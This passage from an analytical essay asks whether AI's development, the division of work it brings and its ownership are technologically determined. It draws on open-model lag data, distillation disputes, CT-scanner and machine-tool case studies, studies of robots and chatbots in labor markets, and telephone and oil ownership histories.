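| General, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, August 2026 | Semafor | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |

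These figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers can't see in advance, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Even ten months is short compared with the time most governments need to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it.

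### Shared inputs and copying

A lag may be short because the capability is easy to find, so that anyone who looks for it soon succeeds, or because the followers started with the same materials as the leaders.

Most AI developers train their models on Nvidia chips, build on the same published methods, such as the transformer, and collect text from the same public web. Staff also move between companies, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Even Barnett and colleagues' estimate of when GPT-4 became possible relies on Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia spent its early years making graphics chips for video games. If fewer people had played those games, the computing power might have come later, and so might GPT-4.

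When developers share inputs, their successes are weaker evidence that a capability was easy to build. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers try to build the same capability and all succeed. Each had a 90% chance of success if the capability was easy, or a 50% chance if it was hard. If they worked independently, ten successes are (0.9 / 0.5)^10, or about 357, times as likely for an easy capability as for a hard one. If they all relied on one published method, so that they would succeed or fail together, ten successes are only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, times as likely, the same ratio as for a single success. Real AI developers are somewhere between these extremes.

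Some developers may also have copied others through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as common and legitimate when companies use it on their own models. But Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and trained their own models on the results. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

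The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the Chinese side disputes the charge. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is standard practice and that Anthropic wants to hold back a rival country. United States agencies have since accused six Chinese companies, but none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Moonshot may have developed most of its capabilities itself or copied most of them.

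Copying also weakens one of Barnett and colleagues' historical examples. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a useful machine to itself, but not that the Americans or the French would have invented the same machine if Britain had never existed.

### If one developer withdrew

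Shared inputs weaken the claim that almost any history would have produced today's AI. But they support the claim that one developer's withdrawal would change little, because the remaining developers would still have the chips, papers and data. If OpenAI had closed in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and Google would have kept selling models about as capable as OpenAI's. Anyone who wanted to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one could have used Anthropic's or Google's.

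As with Merton's discoveries, the result would be different if all the leaders stopped together. Moonshot's three-month lag measures how far behind it is while other companies go first. If it depends heavily on their models, a pause by every leading company could delay its next advance by much more than three months. But the weights that Moonshot and others have already published would still be available.

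A single developer also matters more if we define the capability to include who can run it. If Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to itself, closed models would still have been able to write the same software. But until another developer published a model that good, nobody outside a few companies could have run one on their own computers.

### Would another history have led here?

Kelly sets out the strong version of convergence, in which replaying history would produce "the very same sequence of inventions" in much the same order. Clancy took a middle position in 2022, drawing on several bodies of economic research to argue that the timing, order and details of inventions depend strongly on what came before, even if the major paradigms recur.

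Clancy's case for this dependence begins with the number of possible technologies. Inventors often combine existing things, and a hundred components can form 161,700 combinations of three. Nobody can try them all, and Clancy thinks people search haphazardly. A few of the ideas they find get an early lead, often by accident, and the lead then attracts more money and research. Cars may be an example. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who built a timeline of over 1,550 technologies and described it in the magazine Asterisk, notes that electric cars existed by 1881, before petrol ones. But once every town had petrol stations and mechanics, a petrol car was more useful than an electric one, regardless of which motor was better. The transformer may have a similar advantage today, because chipmakers design for it and thousands of researchers know how to improve it.

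Clancy also gives reasons why the course of history is limited. Most combinations may be useless, which would leave far fewer worth finding. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, so people can discover them by many routes. Inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead and abandon an idea before building it. A society without the transformer might therefore still build machines that write programs, perhaps thirty years later and with a quite different method.

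The figures on independent discovery fit this middle position. Clancy tentatively estimates, in an article that (Roughly) Daily quotes, that around 2 to 3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within ten years. These rates look low beside Merton's view that independent discovery is the normal pattern. But they don't prove that the other inventions depended on one person, since people usually stop trying to invent something once they can buy it. Clancy also finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Convergence is therefore more plausible for AI in 2026, when every large technology company is looking for the next advance, than for early research on neural networks, which few people expected to lead anywhere.

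An invention can appear long after all its parts exist. An hourglass needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years ago. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass that Fortier-Dubois found is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks. The need for blown glass doesn't explain this delay of more than a thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inventions always follow soon after they become possible.

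### Societies that took other routes

Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs and the Spanish because the ideal way to find what different histories have in common is to compare societies that had no contact with one another. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, thinks such comparisons must also include cases that don't fit the pattern. In *No True Scotland* he cites Cahokia, in North America, which became a large and dominant hierarchical society without any writing. The cities of the Indus Valley had agriculture, a script, trade and monuments, but were much more egalitarian than the earliest states of their time. If that is right, monarchs and hereditary nobles don't come automatically with cities.

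People often dismiss these cases on the grounds that the societies weren't true technological civilizations, and Maas examines five ways of deciding which ones were:

- If a civilization is any society with the familiar signs, such as stone monuments and a standing army, then it is circular to say that all civilizations developed them.
- If the test is lasting art, it favours people who built in stone. Around the second century the Kushan built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were hundreds of feet tall, and lightning eventually burned them down.
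- If the test is how well a society treated its people, many of the most famous ancient states fail it.
- If the test is survival, there are cases of states that fell to rivals with simpler technology.
- If the test is whether a society helped bring about the industrial revolution, we would first have to know what caused it. Historians variously credit coal, population, printing, a culture of improvement and long periods of peace, and each answer makes different earlier technologies important.

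Maas accepts that recent societies teach us more about our own, but he wants researchers to include the older cases and weigh each one instead of excluding them all at the start.

Maas himself quotes Heilbroner's view that technology follows a predictable path mainly under capitalism, and this view gives determinists a good reply. Today, chip designers in Korea and Brazil face similar prices and many of the same rivals. If Heilbroner is right, we should expect ancient societies to have differed, and we can learn little about AI from their differences.

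But a determinist who gives this reply can't also rely on the Aztecs. If premodern societies count as evidence, so does Cahokia. If they don't, the only evidence left is from the modern world, where almost nobody invents in isolation, so the cases most like AI are the least independent. The reply also implies that convergence comes from market pressure rather than from the nature of the problem, and people can partly change the market's rules.

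Another defence from Barnett and colleagues is that only the specifics varied. The Mesopotamians wrote on clay, the Egyptians on papyrus and the Chinese on bamboo, but all of them wrote. This accounts for the different materials, but not for Cahokia, where people seem to have managed without writing. Perhaps they would have invented it if their society had lasted longer, but unless someone specifies how much longer, no evidence could count against that claim.

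### Why order and timing matter

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that every history ends with the same technologies, the order in which they arrive could make a large difference to the people who live through it. Bostrom called the attempt to influence this order differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and his co-authors, including Dafoe, developed the idea and proposed that governments look for technologies that reduce the risks of others, or that can safely replace them, and try to influence which come first.

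The risk from a new capability depends on how long it is available before there is a defence against it. If a tool for attacking computers appears in March and the defence in September, people are exposed for six months. If the tool's developer holds it back until July, they are exposed for two. If the tool and the defence both appear a year earlier, the length of exposure doesn't change.

In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind, so the defenders had a head start of about four months.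 Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they have an interest in presenting its decision as a success. Also, after a flaw is found, someone still has to repair it and send the repair to users.

That last step can come too late. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes some time before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use a published fix to work out an attack on people who were still waiting for it. Mozilla could shorten this period by delivering updates faster, even though it has no influence over what Z.ai releases.

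The same reasoning applies to human influence. Suppose two countries both end up using AI to assess benefit claims. In the first, before any agency buys the system, parliament passes a law requiring an official to review every refusal. In the second, parliament passes the same law five years later, after the agencies have dismissed their experienced staff. Both countries now have the same technology and the same law, but in the second there may be nobody left who can tell when the system is wrong.

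Choosing whether the threat or the protection comes first is harder when one technology is both. The ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic could only choose who got the ability first. Such a head start lasts roughly until another developer catches up, which currently takes four to seven months for hacking.

### What would settle the question

Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof would require running history more than once, with disturbances, and getting the same result each time. The nearest substitute would be a developer that shared very little with the others, using chips of a separate design, a learning method other than the transformer, training text that no AI had written, and few people from rival companies. If it still produced a model that wrote software about as well as Claude, at about the same time,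 that would be much stronger evidence than another model from the existing industry. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have had too little money.

Researchers could run a more modest test sooner. American companies are trying to stop others from distilling their models. If they succeed and the best Chinese open-weight models stay three or four months behind, copying was probably not the main reason for the short lag. If they succeed and the lag grows to a year or more, copying probably was the main reason, although researchers would have to separate the effect of blocking distillation from the effect of American limits on chip exports to China.

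## Whether the same technology leads to the same division of work

Even if every developer ends up with much the same AI, hospitals and factories may still divide the work differently between people and machines. Researchers can test this by comparing the jobs people do in several workplaces that use the same technology. They did this with medical scanners and machine tools in the 1980s and later with industrial robots, and they have begun to do it with AI.

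### One scanner in two hospitals

The organisational researcher Stephen Barley watched two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, start using CT scanners. These produce cross-sectional X-ray pictures of the body. A technologist runs the scanner and a radiologist, who is a doctor, interprets the pictures, but it wasn't clear which of them should decide how to carry out each scan. Barley began observing before the scanners arrived, continued for almost nine months afterwards, and published the results in 1986.

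*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells what Stephen Barley saw at Suburban hospital. Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and two technologists who didn't. The radiologist explained what he wanted, the technologists showed they could do it, and by the end of the third week they were starting to solve problems together. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. Technologists had to teach them without appearing to, and some of the radiologists asked technologists what the pictures showed. The new radiologists were afraid of making a serious mistake and became hostile. They eventually withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine scanning decisions alone.

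Urban had two doctors who knew about CT, but its eight technologists had all come from other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without explaining them, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists could see no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next. The doctors decided that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and took even more control. They once tried staying away, but the technologists followed them to their office with questions, and about two weeks later the doctors came back. Technologists gained more discretion only after Urban transferred the four it thought least competent and brought in radiologists who were new to CT. Unlike the newcomers at Suburban, these radiologists asked for help openly and stayed to guide the scans.

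Both hospitals therefore brought in inexperienced radiologists, who gave up the scanning room at Suburban but shared it with the technologists at Urban. Barley suggested that the outcomes differed because of how much the radiologists and technologists knew relative to each other. If so, managers had some control over the outcome, because they decided whom to hire and when to rotate them. Black and colleagues built a mathematical model from his account and found that a hospital is likely to benefit soonest when doctors and technologists have similar expertise in operating the scanner.

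Barley's statistics are less convincing than his narrative. He fitted straight lines to the percentage of operating decisions that doctors made, although a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome*, reanalysed the data with methods he considered more suitable. He found no difference in how fast the two departments shifted decisions to technologists, or in how many phases they went through. The podcast Talking About Organizations also describes Urban as reaching a similar result by a different path.

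Two departments can change at the same rate from different starting points, so Urban's doctors may still have kept more of the decisions throughout, as Barley reported. But Hunter's result makes it harder to claim that the same scanner changed the two hospitals in different directions. In both, technologists ended up deciding more than they had at the start. Barley observed Urban for only 37 weeks, which is too short to show whether the remaining difference would have lasted.

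### Who programs the machine

Around the same time, factories were buying computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program. Either the machinist who runs the machine or a planner in an office can write the program, which sets the cutting tools, their speeds and the order of the cuts. If the planner writes it and the machinist only loads the metal, the machinist's job takes much less skill.

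Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues (1982), in *New Technology and Craftsmen's Skills in Great Britain and West Germany*, suggested that each country would use the machines according to its own traditions of work. To investigate, the four researchers paired British and West German companies by plant size and batch size, and interviewed people in each. Chiles (1986) describes their findings in a thesis on the use of these machines.

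The two countries differed most in large plants that made small batches, especially in turning (shaping round parts on a lathe). In the British plants, planners wrote the programs. When operators at one plant tried to improve them, managers locked the controls. The German companies tried to "make use of intelligence on the shop floor". One paid operators overtime to write programs at home. Another moved people between the office and the workshop, so that about half its operators had programming experience.

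Training helps explain this. British companies recruited and trained craft and technical apprentices separately. In Germany everyone began with a craft apprenticeship, and those who wanted to become technicians then studied further. A German planner had therefore usually learned to cut metal, and a German machinist had learned enough to write a program. Daly, Hitchens and Wagner, in *Productivity, Machinery and Skills in a Sample of British and German Manufacturing*, found the same gap in training when they visited 45 firms in 1983 and 1984. About half the shop-floor workers in their German firms had completed an apprenticeship or something similar, compared with a quarter in the British ones. All sixteen German production foremen had passed craft examinations, while only two of the sixteen British ones had even served an apprenticeship.

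This affects who could have chosen differently. A British factory owner could unlock the controls in an afternoon, but he couldn't hire thousands of machinists whom nobody had trained. Changing the usual division of work across British industry would have taken the government, employers and unions many years.

A smaller case shows that a single company could choose who did the programming. Chiles describes a toolmaking company in the Sheffield area that bought a computer-controlled milling machine and let the man who set it up write its programs. The machine worked well, but soon he was the only person who could program it, and he was also the union representative negotiating his own pay rise. When the company needed a second machine, managers bought a more expensive model so that they could give the programming to an engineer. The engineer was often busy elsewhere, and the machine stood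 idle until he came. Efficiency doesn't explain this choice, since the managers gave up some output to regain control of the workshop.

### How large the national difference was

The contrast between Britain and Germany is easy to exaggerate. In milling, firms in both countries tended to keep programming out of the workshop. In small plants that made large batches, the researchers found few differences between the countries, and operators mostly loaded and unloaded the machine. Chiles cites a separate German survey from 1981, in which 78% of operators used programs from a programming department and 14% wrote their own. German firms were more willing to involve machinists, but most machinists still worked from programs that someone else had written.

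The machines also differed, and only some made it easy to write a program at the controls. Maryellen Kelley re-examined case studies from several countries in 1986 and found no general tendency for computer-controlled machines to make jobs either less or more skilled. She thought the form of the technology could help explain the variation, along with other factors such as industrial relations and how each workplace had previously organised its work. To the extent that firms bought different machines, the variation between firms is weaker evidence of how much freedom a given machine leaves in dividing the work.

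Competition in this case favoured the German approach, which gave people a larger role, but it had not removed these differences. Daly and colleagues compared six pairs of firms making similar products and found that output per worker was on average 63% higher in Germany. They attributed most of the gap to basic things, such as how often machines broke down and how well workers maintained them, and less to computer control. A few British firms did move towards the German approach. One had put semi-skilled operators on its machines, found that quality fell and the machines stood idle too often, and was switching to skilled operators.

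But the number of first-year craft and technician trainees in British engineering fell from 28,000 in 1967 to 9,000 in 1983, and Daly and colleagues expected the gap in skills to grow. They had planned to compare ordinary screws, but German firms had stopped making them because of competition from the Far East, so the researchers compared a more specialised type. A country with skilled workers can keep its way of working by moving into products that need them. This may be why national differences can survive strong competition for decades, but these studies cover only a few years and can't show that they did.

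### Robots in America and Germany

Industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint and move parts, mostly in factories. Studies of them cover whole countries and measure jobs and wages instead of who makes decisions. *Robots and Jobs* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2020) estimated the robots' effect on local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors, 2021) did the same for Germany between 1994 and 2014.

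Both teams estimated each area's exposure to robots from the number of robots in each industry and the area's mix of industries. A town full of car factories counts as highly exposed and a town of hotels as barely exposed. They also used figures on robots in other countries to reduce the risk of confusing the effect of robots with that of a local boom or slump.

In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment, because new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Existing factory workers usually stayed with their employer, often in a different occupation, and the lost jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have taken. An earlier version of the study (2017) found that medium-skilled machine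 operators lost earnings while managers gained. In areas with more robots, workers' share of total income also fell.

Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States, so the number of robots can't explain why Germany did better. One plausible explanation is that German employees have elected works councils, which can bargain over dismissals and retraining. Wage restraint in return for secure jobs would fit the 2017 results. But neither study tests this by comparing otherwise similar factories with and without a works council.

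Other differences between the countries could also be responsible:

- Trade: Germany exported a great deal to China and Eastern Europe in this period, and growing exporters can automate without shrinking. Both teams took account of trade, but adjusting for imports from China doesn't remove every difference in demand.
- Industry mix: a large share of German robots were in car factories, and Germany also makes robots, so some of the spending on them supported German jobs.
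- Measurement: the figures count robots by country and industry, so researchers had to estimate how many each area had. They also treat a small robot and a large one as equal.
- Method: comparing areas shows whether exposed places did worse than others. Getting from that to a national total requires further assumptions, for example about how far cheaper goods helped people elsewhere.

Whether the two countries look alike also depends on which outcome we compare. Robots reduced the number of factory jobs in both, but the countries differed in who bore the losses, since German factories largely protected the people they already employed and hired fewer newcomers. Deployment seems to have left more room for choice about who lost out than about whether factories needed fewer people.

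### What people do with the same AI

Comparing how people use one company's AI model around the world comes close to holding the technology fixed. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report sorted conversations with its model Claude into automation, where someone hands over a whole task, and augmentation, where the person and the model work on it together. On the Claude app, the two were about equally common. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, about 77% of use was automation. In countries where people used Claude more, they also tended more toward augmentation, even after Anthropic adjusted for the kinds of task.

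The same model can be an assistant in one place and a replacement in another. But the gap between the app and business software partly reflects what each is for, since a task that software runs thousands of times a night has no person there to discuss it. The labels also describe conversations, not jobs. A lawyer who has Claude write a whole summary may use the saved hour to see another client, while a firm whose lawyers work closely with Claude may need fewer of them.

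In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in eleven occupations that seemed exposed to chatbots, such as accountants, teachers and software developers. By the end of 2024, chatbots had had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the study ruled out average effects of more than about 2%. Employers' choices did affect use, with 83% of workers using chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they didn't.

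Using records from a large payroll company, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks.

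The studies don't show that Denmark protects its workers better. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, while the American one found its effect among people at the start of their careers. Both results could hold in the same country, as they did with robots in Germany. Rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies may also have hurt young Americans more, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate such causes from AI. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can finish much longer tasks without help.

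### Fewer call-centre workers, but more in the Philippines

Call centres are one of the first industries in which AI can do much of the job. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Yet the *Straits Times* reported the following month that the Philippine industry association said its members had added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

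Both figures can be right. The Philippine one covers business process firms as well as contact centres, so it includes people who do bookkeeping or process insurance claims for foreign companies. It also covers a single year, while Revelio Labs measured the change since the end of 2023. An industry association has an interest in reporting growth, though that doesn't make its figure wrong.

There may also be a real difference between the countries, because automating a call saves less money where wages are low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a call costs $6 with an American worker, $1.50 with a Filipino worker and $2 with AI. A company that had kept its calls in the United States can save $4 on each by using AI, or $4.50 by moving them to the Philippines. It might give AI the simple calls and send the difficult ones to the Philippines, which would then gain fewer jobs than the United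 States lost.

In that case the Philippine jobs would depend on a narrow gap in cost. If AI became as good on difficult calls and its cost fell to 50 cents, the company would have the same reason to automate in both countries. Growth in 2025 would then show that the same technology can arrive at different times in different labour markets, not that the Philippines had found a lasting way to keep people in these jobs. Revelio Labs found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. AI may eventually do many of those jobs too.

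### If nobody needed the workers

All this evidence comes from technologies that still needed people. Suburban's technologists gained authority because the doctors couldn't run the scanner, and German machinists were valuable because somebody had to correct new programs when they went wrong. A sceptic can therefore accept every difference between the hospitals, factories and countries and still argue that they show only how employers organise people they need, not whether employers will keep people once the technology can do without them.

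The machine-tool study gives this objection some support. British and German companies organised small-batch work differently, and that work needed frequent human judgement. In large-batch work, the same program could run for days, and the operator became a loader in both countries. So the national difference mostly disappeared where the work needed less judgement from the operator. If AI reduces the need for human judgement in most work, the same could happen to differences between hospitals or between countries. The German escape into specialised products would also stop working, because it depends on skilled people making some products better.

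However, workers who only load machines can still have some influence. German employees who did this work could vote for a works council, and their company still needed their manual labour even if it didn't need their judgement. If AI could do everything, any role workers kept would depend on something else, such as a law that only a doctor may approve a diagnosis. The Sheffield toolmaker is weak evidence that inefficient arrangements can survive, since its managers accepted idle machines to keep control. But those managers had the power to make that choice, and workers whom nobody needs might not have that power.

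We can't tell from these studies how long such a role would last, because none includes a workplace where AI alone did the whole job as well as people and AI together. Such workplaces may soon be common enough to study. Researchers could follow hundreds of employers that install the same AI system, starting before it arrives, as Barley did, and continuing for ten years. They would need to record who makes each kind of decision, how often people overrule the system and whether overruling it changes anything. They would also need to regularly test how well the system performs alone, to tell when people had stopped improving the results.

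If employers everywhere kept people in charge only while people improved the results, and then dropped them within a few years, the sceptic would be right about deployment. If people in some countries or industries were still making the decisions long afterwards, and their employers hadn't lost most of their business to rivals, deployment would be more open than the sceptic believes. For call centres, a first step would be to count workers in every country using the same definition, and to record how many calls AI handles from start to finish. If the number of call-centre workers in the Philippines fell soon after AI became cheaper than employing them, that would suggest that low wages had only delayed the change.

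## Whether a technology determines who owns it

People whose work AI had replaced could still live well, and perhaps keep some influence, if they owned part of the AI. That depends on whether there is any choice about who owns it. Cohen expected ownership to take, in the long run, whatever form helps technology grow. The telephone and oil industries are useful tests of this idea because both spread to many countries and had different kinds of owners.

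### What a technology requires

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular form of authority from technologies that are only compatible with one. The atom bomb requires a strict chain of command, even in a democracy, because no country can let individual soldiers decide when to use it. Solar power is compatible with independent households owning the panels on their roofs, but it doesn't require this, because an electricity company can also cover a desert with the same panels.

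Winner also separated the authority needed to operate a technology from the authority that governs the society around it. A ship in a storm may need a captain everyone obeys, yet a country with many ships can still hold elections. But he worried that the authority a technology needs could spread to the rest of society. A country that used plutonium as an everyday fuel, for example, might start spying on its citizens to prevent theft.

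Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of chips working together for months. The developer must control a large budget and data centre, but it could be a company, a government or a group of universities. Running a finished model takes much less computing power, and a hospital can run a published one on computers it owns or rents. So AI seems to need a large organisation to train it, but not any particular owner.

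This could change if models became more dangerous. If anyone could use a published model to make a biological weapon, governments might insist on a few closely guarded owners, as they do with atom bombs. AI would then require concentrated control because of the harm it could do, even if many organisations could afford to build it.

### One telephone, different owners

Believers in convergence often cite the telephone, because Alexander Graham Bell's patent application and Elisha Gray's notice of a similar invention reached the United States Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Without Bell, Americans would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But countries soon differed on who should own them.

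Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* traces the disagreement to the telegraph. The US Post Office ran the first American telegraph line, and the postmaster general wanted to keep it. Congress wouldn't pay to extend the line, so in 1847 the Post Office leased it to a private operator. Private companies built the rest of the telegraph network, and later the telephone network.

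Bell's company lost its legal monopoly when its main patents expired in the 1890s, and rivals set up their own exchanges. Purple Motes' *leaders in the early spread of telephone service* (2010) quotes the historian Milton Mueller's estimate that, from around 1904 to 1914, more than 55% of Americans lived in places with two unconnected exchanges. A shopkeeper there needed two telephones to take calls from every customer. In 1913 AT&T, the successor to Bell's company, reached a settlement with the government that left it a private monopoly under public regulation.

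In Britain, the Post Office bought the telegraph companies in 1870. In 1880 a court ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph, under an Act that Parliament had passed before Bell invented the telephone. Private telephone companies therefore needed a licence from the Post Office, which was also their competitor. The Post Office took over the long-distance lines in 1896 and bought the largest private company's whole system on 1 January 1912. It soon had a monopoly everywhere except Hull, where the city council kept its own network, according to the National Archives' *Records created or inherited by the Post Office Telegraph and Telephone Service*.

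France licensed three private companies, which soon merged. HSE University's *How the Telephone Conquered the World. Episode Six* describes how the network nearly stayed private. In 1887 the responsible minister, Félix Granet, proposed a bill to give private operators much wider rights. His successor, Pierre Tirard, wanted a larger role for the state, and France nationalised the network in 1889.

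All three countries therefore ended up with a near-monopoly, but they differed in who owned it and whom its managers answered to. AT&T's managers answered to shareholders and public regulators, while the British and French networks belonged to government ministries. Accountability also varied among state-owned networks. In Germany, where the state also ran the telephones, an 1892 law required parliament to approve every increase in charges, which gave its members a regular chance to complain about the service.

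Technology doesn't fully explain even the telephone monopolies. They had a technical advantage, since a telephone is more useful when it can reach everybody, but a law requiring rival networks to connect could have provided much of the same benefit. The telecommunications scholar Eli Noam traces the state monopolies to the postal monopolies of the sixteenth century, and finds that people justified them by economies of scale only much later. Wallsten found in *Ringing in the 20th century* that some countries, especially in Scandinavia, allowed vigorous private competition at the start of the twentieth century.

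Wallsten (2005), in *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation*, used European data to examine why some governments took control of telephone service. The main factor was whether the state already ran the telegraph. Countries that allowed competition and didn't threaten to seize companies' property had more telephones and lower prices, even in rural areas. The state monopolies still lasted for generations. A French customer with a bad line couldn't switch to a Swedish company, so competition between countries did little to end them.

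The United States also tried public control without public ownership. In August 1918, during the First World War, the government took over the telephone and telegraph lines. Long-distance charges rose by about 20%, the public turned against the arrangement, and the government returned the lines to their owners after a year. The takeover was easy to reverse because the private companies still existed and voters could put pressure on Congress.

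Telephone ownership did eventually converge. Britain sold just over half of British Telecom in 1984, Japan and Germany followed, and in 1998 most of the European Union opened its telephone markets to full competition. A determinist could attribute this to telephone technology, which had changed a great deal by then, but the governments were also copying one another and following a common deadline. Even if technology was the main cause, the British and American networks had different kinds of owner for more than seventy years before that.

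### Oil money and the need for citizens

Oil can pay for a government while employing very few of its citizens, so it is a partial test of Keller's fear that rulers will neglect people whose work they don't need. If the income alone decided how rulers behave, oil should have had similar effects in most countries that have a lot of it.

Natural resources have been linked to slower economic growth in some countries but not in others. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik compared 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. Resources went with slower growth where ambitious people could gain more by seizing resource income than by producing something. The effect was weaker where courts and officials were more reliable, and they estimated that 15 of the 87 countries had good enough institutions to escape it. But an economy can grow quickly under a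 government that ignores its citizens, so this is only indirect evidence about citizens' influence.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined whether relying on oil and minerals makes countries less democratic. Many earlier studies had compared countries with oil to countries without it, but countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark differed long before anyone drilled for oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their reliance grew.

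Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that dictatorships with oil were less likely to become democracies, but only since the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or demanded a far larger share. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil helped rulers resist democracy only once the money went to them. However, oil prices also rose steeply in the 1970s, which makes it hard to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of having much more money.

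Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal centre their explanation on ownership in *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010). They compared five countries that shared the Soviet oil industry until 1991 and then chose different owners. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, for example, kept their oil under state control, while Russia sold much of its industry to Russian businessmen. Jones Luong and Weinthal argue that private Russian owners led to a better tax system, because the companies wanted predictable tax bills and the government had to bargain for money it couldn't just take from its own oil company.

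That arrangement was fragile. From 2003 the Russian government prosecuted the owner of Yukos, then one of the country's largest oil companies, and most of the company's assets ended up with a state company. Private ownership had restrained the government only while it was unable or unwilling to overturn that ownership. The people who bargained with the government were also a few very rich men, so the better tax system doesn't show that the public had influence.

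Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. The state owns a large part of the industry, taxes the rest heavily and saves much of the revenue in a fund that invests abroad. State ownership of oil is therefore compatible with democracy. But when companies found Norway's first big oilfield in 1969, its constitution was already 155 years old and women had been able to vote for 56 years. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive a large income that takes few workers to produce, but not that a country can build such institutions after the money has started to arrive.

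This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI begins to replace workers. But Norway is an easier case than full automation would be, because an oil-rich state still needs people to work as police officers, soldiers and clerks.

### How many companies can afford to compete

The cost of building AI favours a small number of owners. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a developer pays a very large sum to train a model, then relatively little each time somebody uses it. A company with a hundred million customers can therefore spread the training cost more thinly than one with ten million. The same model can also edit a letter, plan a holiday or check a program for errors, so its developer can enter many industries without building a new model for each.

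Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computation for leading models had grown about threefold a year. Whether this drives companies out depends on how fast the market grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers pay developers $120 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and that a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to develop. The market can then support twelve developers. If the development cost triples in a year while the surplus over running costs doubles, the market can support eight, and after another such year only five.

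They also describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, which may increase its lead. If AI could improve itself without much human help, one company might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

So far, though, sales have become less concentrated. Economists usually measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index:

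index = 10,000 × the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares

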